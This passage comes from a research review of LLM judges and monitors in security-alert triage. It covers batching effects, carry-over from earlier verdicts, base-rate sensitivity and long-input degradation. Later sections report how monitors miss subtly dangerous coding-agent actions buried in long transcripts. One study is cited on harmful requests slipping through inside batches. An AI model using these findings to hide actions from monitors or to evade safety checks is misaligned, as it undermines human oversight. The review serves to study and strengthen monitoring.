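Taking the majority vote over fifteen different batches doesn't restore the single-item verdicts either. The majority disagreed with them on 8% to 18% of decisions, compared with 11% to 20% for one random batch. Batching therefore pushes some verdicts consistently in one direction. But in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did when the two disagreed.

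*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) also found no change to the prompt that solved the problem. It tested models that score several documents in one prompt and keep those above a threshold. Five trained models ranked the documents almost equally well, but when the order of the documents changed, the sets they kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84. Training a model to give the same scores in different orders reduced the problem.

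### Why other studies find batching safe

Pipal and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They gave eight commercial models 3,962 human-labeled tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy at one. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points, but only at 250 or more tweets per prompt. Part of the loss came from the many answers that were unreadable.

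These results are compatible with those of Xie and Alanwar because the two studies measured different things. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they could see how accuracy changed with batch size but not whether a tweet's label depended on its neighbors. Two runs that are each 85% accurate could disagree on anywhere from none to 30% of yes-or-no labels. The commercial models may also have been more stable than the small open ones, but measuring accuracy can't show whether they were.

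How much the difference matters depends on what the verdicts are for. A researcher estimating what share of tweets support a policy can tolerate errors that cancel out. A security team acts on each verdict separately, so wrongly escalating a harmless alert doesn't make up for closing an alert about a real attack.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, did count individual changed decisions, on a task that looks more like triage. Literature reviewers have to screen hundreds or thousands of abstracts to find the few papers that belong in a review. Hida and colleagues had two models screen abstracts for five reviews, first with one abstract per prompt and then with 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. The table gives the net change, in percentage points,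 in the share of papers that each model included.

| Papers that belong in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more papers when relevant ones were rare and far fewer when they were common, as if every batch contained a moderate number. Only one review had a high share of relevant papers, so this may be a coincidence. Telling the models the true share made little difference, and in batches it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions.

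An overall score can improve even when a model misses relevant papers it used to find. In the review with 3.5% relevant papers, Llama's F2 score, which favors finding relevant papers, rose from 0.37 to 0.46. The model newly included 101 papers, 29 of them relevant, but the published counts imply that it also dropped 13 papers, all relevant. With the same changes in alert triage, a security team would detect 16 more threats on balance, but the model would close 13 threats it used to escalate.

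Each condition ran only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. This is a bigger concern for GPT-5-mini, which Pipal and colleagues say always samples its answers with some randomness.

### Several questions about one case

Operators can also save money by asking many questions about one case in a single prompt. A triage agent might have to say whether a login came from a known device, whether the user had permission, and whether any files left the network. On short texts, combining questions has little effect on accuracy. When Pipal and colleagues asked ten questions per prompt about each tweet instead of one, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano.

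Checking several requirements in one call can reduce accuracy when the evidence is long and messy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge whether an AI system's work meets specific requirements. The work included research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and full records of coding agents' commands, errors and repairs, averaging 49,400 tokens. Checking several requirements per call made little difference for the reports. For the coding records, all six models tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by ten points or more.

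That is a large loss, because these six models averaged only 74% to 84% on the full set of coding records when they checked one requirement at a time, and guessing would score 50%. The exact size is uncertain because the batching test used a fifth of the benchmark, which is about 170 requirements for the coding records. If the proportions of the full set held, the agent had violated only about 30 of them. Violations make up half the score, so a few extra errors on those could move it by several points. Still, every model lost accuracy, and a triage agent has to read records like these when the monitored system is another AI.

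Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found smaller losses on answers to medical and scientific questions. Checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight. The weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more permissive, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

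### How often judges change their verdicts anyway

Some verdicts would change even without batching. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which of two answers was better, and sent each prompt twice. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on everyday user questions, and less than 3% on math and science questions with a definite answer. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most another 6 verdicts in 100, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

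Changing the instructions has a similarly modest effect on clear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models decide whether answers to 600 very difficult exam questions were correct. Making the instructions more or less detailed changed 2.5% of verdicts, and switching to another model changed 4.1%. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, the figures were 17.5% and 36.5%. Some of that increase results from how the researchers defined ambiguous answers, as those on which the judges disagreed most.

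| What changed | Judges | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | Five 2026 models, everyday questions (Lukassen and colleagues) | 2–9% |
| Detail of the instructions | Ten models, exam answers (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | 2.5% |
| The model itself | Same ten models | 4.1% |
| New random batch of 25 | Five models of 4–9 billion parameters, comments and science answers (Xie and Alanwar) | 11–22% |
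| New random batch of 25 | Four models of 14–32 billion parameters, same tasks | 6–15% |
| One abstract per prompt → 20 | Llama 3.3 70B (Hida and colleagues) | 5.6–26.7% |
| One abstract per prompt → 20 | GPT-5-mini | 1.3–14.0% |

The rows come from different tasks, and how ambiguous the items are seems to matter at least as much as what changed. The fairest comparison is within Xie and Alanwar's study, where a new batch changed at least about twice as many decisions as a trivial edit did on the same comments and science answers. But the models in the batching rows are either small or more than a year old, while the judges that barely react to the order of two answers are current. Newer models might be less sensitive to batching too, although the larger model was not always less sensitive. Qwen3-32B changed 17% of its decisions on comments when they came in a batch, compared with 14% for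 Qwen3-8B.

### One item per prompt, with shared instructions

The reliable way to stop items from affecting each other is to give each one its own prompt. This costs less than it used to, because providers can store the processed form of a prompt's opening and reuse it at a discount, which is known as prompt caching. If the shared instructions take S tokens, each alert takes L tokens and cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, one alert per prompt costs

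cS + L

per alert. A batch of k alerts without caching costs S/k + L for each. Xie and Alanwar report that Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth of the normal price or less for cached tokens on their current models.

In the invented example, a c of 0.1 lowers the cost to 700 tokens per alert, or 7 million for the day. That is 72% less than the original 25 million, compared with a 77% saving for batches of 25. Combining batches with caching would lower the cost to 5.1 million. On an organization's own hardware, reusing cached instructions takes almost no compute, so separate prompts with a cache need less compute than batches without one.

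For caching to work, all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, has to come before the alert. The providers only cache openings above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so the 2,000 tokens in the example would be too short for some models. The formula leaves out the cost of first storing the instructions and the cost of the model's output.

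A gap this small makes it hard to justify batching unrelated alerts to save on instructions. But separate prompts may lose some benefits of comparison. The larger models in Xie and Alanwar's study were slightly better at ranking comments by harmfulness in batches, because they gave many comments the same score when they rated them one at a time. An operator could get some of the same benefit by adding a few fixed examples to the instructions shared by every alert.

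### From comments and abstracts to alerts

None of these studies used security alerts, and real threats are much rarer than the harmful comments or relevant papers in most of them. If 1% of alerts are real threats, a threat in a random batch of 25 is the only one there 79% of the time, and if 0.1% are, 98% of the time. The closest comparison is the review with 2.9% relevant papers, where batching made Llama include more papers. If the same increase occurred with alerts, it would add about 780 escalations for every 10,000 alerts. But Gemma and Granite flagged far fewer comments in batches, so a team would have to test its own model to know whether batching raises or lowers the number of escalations.

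Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that models often comply with a harmful request in a batch of harmless ones even after refusing it on its own, and that training on batches reduces the problem. Refusing a request is a different task from recognizing an attack, so this result is a reason to test for the effect in triage but doesn't show that it occurs there.

Because escalations are rare, the overall share of changed verdicts is also misleading. Suppose a change of batch contributes 10% of the variance in scores, which is within the range Xie and Alanwar measured, and the agent escalates 5% of alerts. According to their threshold model, only about 3.6% of verdicts would change from one random batch to another. Half of those would be escalations that became closures, so more than a third of the alerts that the agent escalates in one batch would be closed in another.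 This assumes that the scores of all alerts form a single bell curve. If real threats score far above other alerts, fewer of them would be closed, just as few decisions changed on the easy star ratings.

Rechecking batched verdicts one alert at a time would lose most of the saving from batching. The dangerous mistakes are attacks that were wrongly closed, and closures make up nearly all the verdicts, so nearly every alert would need a second check. Rechecking only the escalations would remove some false alarms but recover no missed attacks.

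Separability is also the wrong goal for related alerts. The comments and abstracts in the experiments were unrelated to each other, but one intruder can set off hundreds of alerts, and a failed login means more when the next alert shows a successful one from the same address. It makes sense to put such alerts in one prompt and ask for a single verdict on the incident, because each alert can be evidence about the others. The experiments give reason not to add alerts about other machines and users just because they arrived in the same minute.

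## Experiments on the influence of earlier verdicts

A triage agent that handles a whole shift in one session might close forty false alarms in a row and then close the next alert too readily, like an analyst who has learned to distrust a noisy rule. Experiments on this carry-over keep an item fixed and change what the model reads before it. In these experiments, earlier verdicts do influence later ones, mainly on close calls. But the effect hardly grows with exposure in most models, and it often pushes later verdicts away from the earlier ones.

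### Histories of "yes" and "no"

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most judged 21 items per task, ten times in a fresh session and ten times after each of several prepared histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with correct answers. These answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split.

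In all three tasks, "yes" means that nothing is wrong, so it corresponds to closing an alert and "no" to escalating it. A run of false alarms therefore resembles the history of mostly "yes" answers.

Temkit concludes that a history pulls answers toward its prevailing answer, with an average shift of about five percentage points. The published numbers show a shift, but not in that direction. Temkit's score is the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, but the change in the share of "yes" answers after mostly-"yes" ones. The average of five points mixes the two. On a common scale, the results are:

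| Earlier answers | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 90% "yes" | +5 points |
| Half "yes", half "no" | +10 points |
| 90% "no" | +11 points |

Every kind of history made the models answer "yes" more often, by about nine points on average. Temkit reads negative scores as fewer "yes" answers, which is arithmetically impossible in places. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 13% in a fresh session and scored −0.30 after balanced histories, but a 13% share can't fall by 30 points. One of the study's examples also contradicts this reading. The same model rejected a comment that a company's CEO should be ashamed ten times out of ten in fresh sessions, then accepted it ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history.

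If these results carried over to triage, a closure would be about five points more likely after a run of closures and about eleven points more likely after a run of escalations. Learned distrust could explain the first effect but not the second. Whether the model has judged other items seems to matter more than what its verdicts were. When Temkit replaced fifty balanced judgments with fifty trivia questions, the shift on code fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

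Answers to clearly bad items hardly changed after any kind of history, so a blatant attack would probably still stand out after a run of closures. An attack that resembles routine work is more like the items that got the most varied answers in fresh sessions. Answers to those items shifted about twice as far, in standard deviations, as answers to items that always got the same answer in fresh sessions. Overall, the most common answer changed in 15% of the combinations of model, item and history (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals).

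Fatigue in people should build up with exposure, but five earlier judgments had about the same effect as fifty. Temkit didn't test fewer than five. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. In a follow-up on code that measured the probability of each answer, its probability of "yes" was 13 points higher after fifty mostly-"yes" turns than after five. This is the study's closest result to alert fatigue, but it comes from one very small model.

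Temkit also added five "no" turns to a balanced history of fifty, either at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and found that their position made no difference. This is weak evidence, because a balanced history without the added turns had shifted the same two models by about as much.

In a more realistic test, three small models judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation, with their own earlier answers in the history. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit describes this as self-reinforcing drift, but also notes that a model unaffected by its earlier answers would say "no" to the bad items at the end too. The answers in this order did not differ significantly from those in fresh sessions. Mixing good and bad items, which Temkit recommends when fresh sessions are impractical, removed the trend but produced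 a larger overall shift of about 12 points.

The exact size of the effects is uncertain because Temkit excluded answers that were not a clear "yes" or "no", which made up 7% of all answers and 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Under the least favorable assumption about what these answers meant, the average effect falls from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.03. The histories were also less extreme than a real alert stream, in which a triage agent might receive thousands of alerts and close 99% of them.

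### A single earlier check

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports that models became more lenient after just one earlier case. Three open models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B) looked for errors in worked solutions to math problems. In some runs, the context already contained an exchange in which the same model had checked a different solution and then repaired it.

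With no earlier exchange, the three models reported errors in 19%, 23% and 69% of correct solutions. The earlier check lowered these false-alarm rates by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 percentage points compared with an equally long exchange about something else. The effect appeared in every model under all five wordings of the instructions. Tests on flawed solutions showed that the criterion had shifted, so the models required more evidence before reporting an error. There was no reliable change in d′, although the test for one was only half as sensitive.

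They present one of their results as contradicting AMEL. Ministral's rate of reported errors fell by another 5.6 points when the solution it had checked earlier was flawed rather than correct. They had expected the opposite, because Temkit describes models as drifting toward their earlier answers. Under the corrected reading of Temkit's numbers, earlier rejections made the next rejection less likely in both studies. Their result was clear only for Ministral, since the other two models often failed to repair the flawed solution or shifted less consistently.

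The shift probably helped in this test. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of the false alarms by hand and found that 82% were wrong, so the models had been reporting too many errors. GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem on ALERT-BENCH, where it closed too many alerts. A stricter criterion would make such a triage agent miss more threats. An operator could create these conditions by letting one agent triage an alert, repair the damage and move to the next alert in the same session.

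Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, varied how rare a problem was instead of what the model had said about earlier ones. Three small models repeated a routine tool call that failed at rates from 20% to 0.01%. When they had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 5% of calls failed, and leveled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Mao expected a collapse when failures became very rare, but none occurred. However, the prompt asked about the failure, so the models didn't have to notice it, and explanation length is at best indirect evidence about vigilance.

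### Verdicts stored with past cases

A triage agent can also encounter earlier verdicts in a fresh session if it looks up similar past cases. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with requests for refunds and insurance payments. The model read a written policy, a request, and three past cases with their recorded decisions. The researchers chose close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four trials and denied in others.

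In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update had removed its cooperative mode. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other cases to discretion. The three past cases differed from this request in only a few details. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six trials when the past cases were recorded as denied, and in all six when the researchers changed only those verdicts to "approve".

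Over 65 requests under nine real companies' and agencies' policies, in paraphrase, DeepSeek approved the following shares:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

DeepSeek approved 55% of requests when it was shown no past cases. When past cases were included, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rate by 33 points on the same requests. On a second set of requests, with invented policies, the increase was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 points each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

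The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, and Luna's was 21 points lower. This is probably because three hours of play looks excessive beside three customers who played for less than two. The effect was about the same on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so the models weren't just correcting mistakes.

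If approving a request corresponds to closing an alert, the top left cell of the table represents a store of correct closures, which led to fewer approvals than having no past cases. The top right cell, which represents wrongly closed attacks, had the highest approval rate. A missed attack can therefore become a precedent for closing the next one, at least if the two are nearly identical.

The recorded decisions had much less effect when the past cases were less similar to the request being decided. Changing the records moved approval by 43 points when the cases were near-copies of that request, but by 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect was only 4 points on requests outside the selected close calls, also with another request's cases. The effect of the facts barely depended on similarity, and was still 22 points with another request's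 cases. Security alerts often repeat almost word for word, so near-copies may be more common in triage than in refund requests.

Yao and colleagues also tested how DeepSeek's earlier decisions in the same conversation affected its next one, without stored cases. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut requests, all correctly, and then a close call. It approved the close call 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. This is again the opposite of repeating earlier verdicts, but the difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 27 points less often to 5 points more often.

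### Checking stored verdicts before use

One safeguard is to have a model decide each past case again from its facts and show the new decision in place of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tested four versions of this on a store of past decisions, a quarter of which they had reversed at random. Without this safeguard, the store moved DeepSeek's decisions about 16 points toward the wrong records. Deciding the cases again reduced this shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the researchers' goal of 70%, and none of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero.

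That measure also penalizes the checking model for its own errors. In an additional analysis, the researchers measured only the pull toward the reversed decisions, and the safeguard did better:

| Method | Random reversals | Reversals among the cases most likely to come up |
|---|---|---|
| Use the stored decisions | 18 points | 40 points |
| Decide the cases again | −2 to 6 points | 5 to 10 points |
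| Show the facts without decisions | 3 points | 17 points |

When the errors were random, leaving out the stored decisions worked about as well as having a model decide the cases again. The test may overstate how well re-deciding works, because DeepSeek had confirmed many of the original decisions and so tended to reproduce them. Real mistakes in a store of closed alerts also aren't random, and a model that wrongly closed an alert about a real attack may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the same evidence.

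An alert can also arrive with a verdict attached, such as a monitor's severity score or another agent's opinion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwikany and colleagues, 2026) studies how an earlier score for the same item anchors a model's judgment. Access to evidence doesn't always prevent anchoring. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It scored the work 0.99 when it had no earlier opinion, but scored it 0.70 and failed it after reading a false "expert" assessment.

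### Telling the model how rare threats are

An operator can convey the history of the alert stream in one sentence, by telling the agent what share of alerts is real. A judge that uses this information correctly adds it to the evidence from the case:

log-odds of a threat = evidence + k × log(base-rate odds)

Here k is 1 for an ideal judge, below 1 for a judge that gives the base rate too little weight, and above 1 for one that gives it too much.

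Laubrock tested how much a stated base rate changes models' judgments by asking them whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, after telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds that a text is AI-written should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The six base models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, while OLMo 3 Think still shifted too little.

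Operators normally use post-trained models for triage, so overreaction may be the greater risk. Suppose a prompt gives the share of real threats as 1% instead of 10%. The odds fall by a factor of 11, but a judge with a k of 2 would respond as if they had fallen by a factor of 121. It would close many more threats than the lower base rate justifies.

How much the models overreacted is uncertain. Gemma 3 4B's shift fell by almost half when the sentence named the share of human texts first. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general, so part of the increase isn't specific to base rates. All six models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and Laubrock didn't test shares as low as those in security work.

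Other models have underreacted to base rates. According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Hida and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B also ignored the stated share of relevant papers in their batches.

### Judges that keep their verdicts

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) found that models often stick to their verdicts when the context should change them. The researchers asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether user requests were safe. When they changed the definition of "unsafe", the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of requests, but changed only about 5%. Removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because the models had already learned a similar one in training.

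Explanations of slang and of events after the models' training did improve their F1 score, by 0.06 on average, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. The models also followed new definitions more than twice as often when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mentions of safety. The models could evidently apply the definitions, but the familiar labels led them to rely on what they had learned in training.

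These results are compatible with overreaction to base rates, partly because the two studies measured different things. Alloula and colleagues counted changed verdicts, while Laubrock measured changes in probability. A large change in probability does not change the verdict if the evidence is far from the threshold. In a third of Laubrock's comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever base rate it was told.

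The tasks also differed in how strong the models' prior judgments were. Training had strongly shaped their judgments of what is unsafe, but they were poor at recognizing AI-written text, so they had little evidence to weigh against a stated base rate on that task. Temkit and Yao and colleagues likewise found the largest effects on close calls. A triage agent could therefore give too much weight to a stated base rate on an ambiguous login and still fail to apply a company's rule that a familiar administrative tool counts as a threat. A closing policy can enforce such a rule without relying on the model to follow it.

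### A fresh session for each alert

Giving each alert a fresh context removes carry-over from earlier alerts, because the verdicts on them are no longer in the context. Temkit recommends this for decisions with serious consequences. It costs less than Temkit suggests, since an operator can still cache the shared instructions. But a fresh context can include verdicts that come with retrieved cases, opinions attached to the alert, or a base rate in the instructions. The operator has to leave those out or test their effects separately.

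Fresh sessions also don't guarantee more accurate verdicts. GPT-4.1 Nano had only a 13% probability of approving code in a fresh session, although Temkit considered 7 of the 21 pieces clearly good. Earlier judgments made models more lenient in that experiment and in the study by Mazaheri and Mazaheri. An operator who switches from one long session to fresh ones may therefore see more escalations. The operator would need to test the model on known threats and known false alarms to see whether the extra escalations are worth the reviewers' time.

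## Experiments on long inputs and irrelevant material

A fresh session keeps earlier verdicts out of a triage agent's context, but the evidence about a single alert can still fill hundreds of pages. A search for one account may return thousands of nearly identical login records, and every further search adds more. When the monitored system is another AI, the evidence is a transcript of everything that system did. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, according to Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot*.

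Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, found that 834 of the 3,207 file reads (26%) Claude Sonnet 4 made on a set of coding tasks opened a file it had already read. Each read adds another full copy of the file to the transcript, and the old copies stay there after the file has changed. A triage agent that reads the transcript has to work out which version was current when the coding model acted.

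### Why a model can lose a fact in a long input

A language model draws on the earlier tokens in its context by giving each of them a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If s* is the model's score for the evidence and sⱼ its score for each other token j, the evidence gets the share

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Suppose each irrelevant token gets one hundred-thousandth of the evidence's weight. Adding 10,000 such tokens would reduce the evidence's share of the total weight only from 100% to 91%, but adding three near-copies with the same score as the evidence would reduce it to 25%. If the additions had no bearing on the verdict, an ideal judge would do no worse in either case, but a real model might.

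Soon after models began to accept long prompts, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that they often underuse information in the middle (cited in Zheng and colleagues). Tests on the RULER benchmark then showed that models can effectively use far less text than advertised. Du and colleagues masked the filler from the model's attention so that it couldn't be a distraction, but accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

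*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) disputes that length itself is what lowers accuracy on long inputs. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text and asked five small open models for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right at least 96% of the time when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when statements about other secret codes were put in the same places.

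That second result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because some of the added statements gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text showed which code was correct, so even an ideal reader could only guess. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time. Similar statements about other things therefore did little harm, at least in short prompts.

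Liu's objection to the experiment by Du and colleagues is stronger. Hiding the filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Hidden filler creates a long gap between positions that models never encounter in training, and this gap may have caused the loss. Added length can still lower accuracy, though. On general exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary neutral text.

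Logic puzzles also suggest that the kind of added text matters more than the amount. In *QMFOL* (2026), models did worse when the puzzle contained 20 irrelevant rules, but 600 tokens of plain filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.7%. Models differ widely in how much irrelevant rules affect them. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 9B solved every four-step puzzle with 128 irrelevant rules, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), irrelevant material that resembled the question made models reason longer and get more answers wrong. For a triage agent, ten records of a similar job on the same server may therefore be a bigger problem than a thousand records from an unrelated program.

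### What current models can do with long inputs

By the second half of 2026, the leading models could reliably find a stated fact in a very long input. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens, and the models came close to the maximum score on tasks that only required recall.

The models that Yen and colleagues tested did much worse when they had to keep track of changes. On tasks such as following balls under swapped cups or counting coins moved between piles, they were often no better than simple guessing strategies. A triage agent may find the line that gave an account administrator rights but misjudge whether the account still had those rights after a dozen later changes. However, Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, whereas a triage agent with the right tools could write a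 short program to replay the changes.

Long chains of evidence are also difficult for models. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a chain of citations connected two scientific papers described in the prompt. Lengthening the prompt from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens made no statistically significant difference for the two models tested. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy did fall from 71% to 60%, and with at most 100 questions per setting, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. Longer chains clearly lowered accuracy. With 16 or more papers in the chain, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question, so their accuracy was no better than guessing.

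The models seem to have stopped searching too early. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right paper 68% of the time. Tran and Saparov then added the option "none of these", which was never correct, and Luna's accuracy dropped to 14%. Luna also wrote only about half as much before answering. Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy dropped from 72% to 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed at 97%. A triage agent can always close the alert, which is a similar option.

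*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four open models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, became more likely to give up on search tasks as failed searches accumulated in their context, long before the context was full. Telling them to keep searching had little effect. Hard questions cause more failed searches, which may explain part of the pattern, but the models also often gave up on easy and moderately difficult questions. GPT-4.1's tendency to close alerts after empty searches could therefore get worse in a long investigation.

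Average accuracy can also hide the effect of irrelevant text, as it did with batching. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four test sets. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points. But some questions became harder and others easier, and on the worst-affected tenth its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, after correction for chance. Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53 points on its worst-affected tenth. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the problem. The affected questions differed almost completely between models, so a second model might catch some threats that the first misses because of padding.

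### Monitors that read long transcripts

Martin and Roger ran the most direct test of whether monitors miss more in long transcripts. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge transcripts in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when the transcript stood alone. The action was hardest to notice in the middle of a long transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after it, the detection rate fell to 5% for a model that did not reason before answering. The rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

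These misses don't contradict the near-perfect recall in *LEAPS*, because a recall question specifies the fact to look for, while a monitor has to notice an action that nobody has described to it. Xu likewise found that models spotted far more data leaks when the instructions told them what to check.

It's unclear whether the monitors' discrimination fell or their criterion became stricter. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions to keep false alarms on harmless transcripts below 2%, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate precisely, so the two explanations can't be told apart in the usual way.

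In another experiment, long transcripts made monitors too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rate an agent's bank transfers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (suspicious). In short transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated forbidden transfers clearly higher than permitted ones for some kinds of violation. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the difference was close to zero, partly because the ratings of permitted transfers had risen.

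Longer transcripts make some monitors less accurate, but not all. Xu gave seven models two transcripts of the same request, which differed only in another customer's private data, and told them to block the answer if it differed between the two. The transcripts ranged from 2 to 64 turns, with the answer in the middle. Five models held steady or improved by up to 9 points as the transcripts grew. Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 72B lost up to 39 points, falling from near perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not distinguish them from the other five.

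The average across the seven models falls smoothly with length, but no individual model behaved that way. An operator who reads only the average would underestimate the danger with two of the models and overestimate it with the rest. All seven are older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and Xu limited each answer to 40 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Newer models that reason first may do better, but an operator can't infer that from their results on short transcripts.

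### Conversation history and the missing warning signs

A triage agent that works in one long session has to keep track of what has changed since the shift began, such as which accounts are locked or which server is under maintenance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this kind of memory with 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each turn reported new events and asked a question that a program could answer exactly. The model saw either the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, or only the latest turn and a correct summary of the current state, written by the program. The table shows the share of correct answers in 30 conversations per model.

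| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

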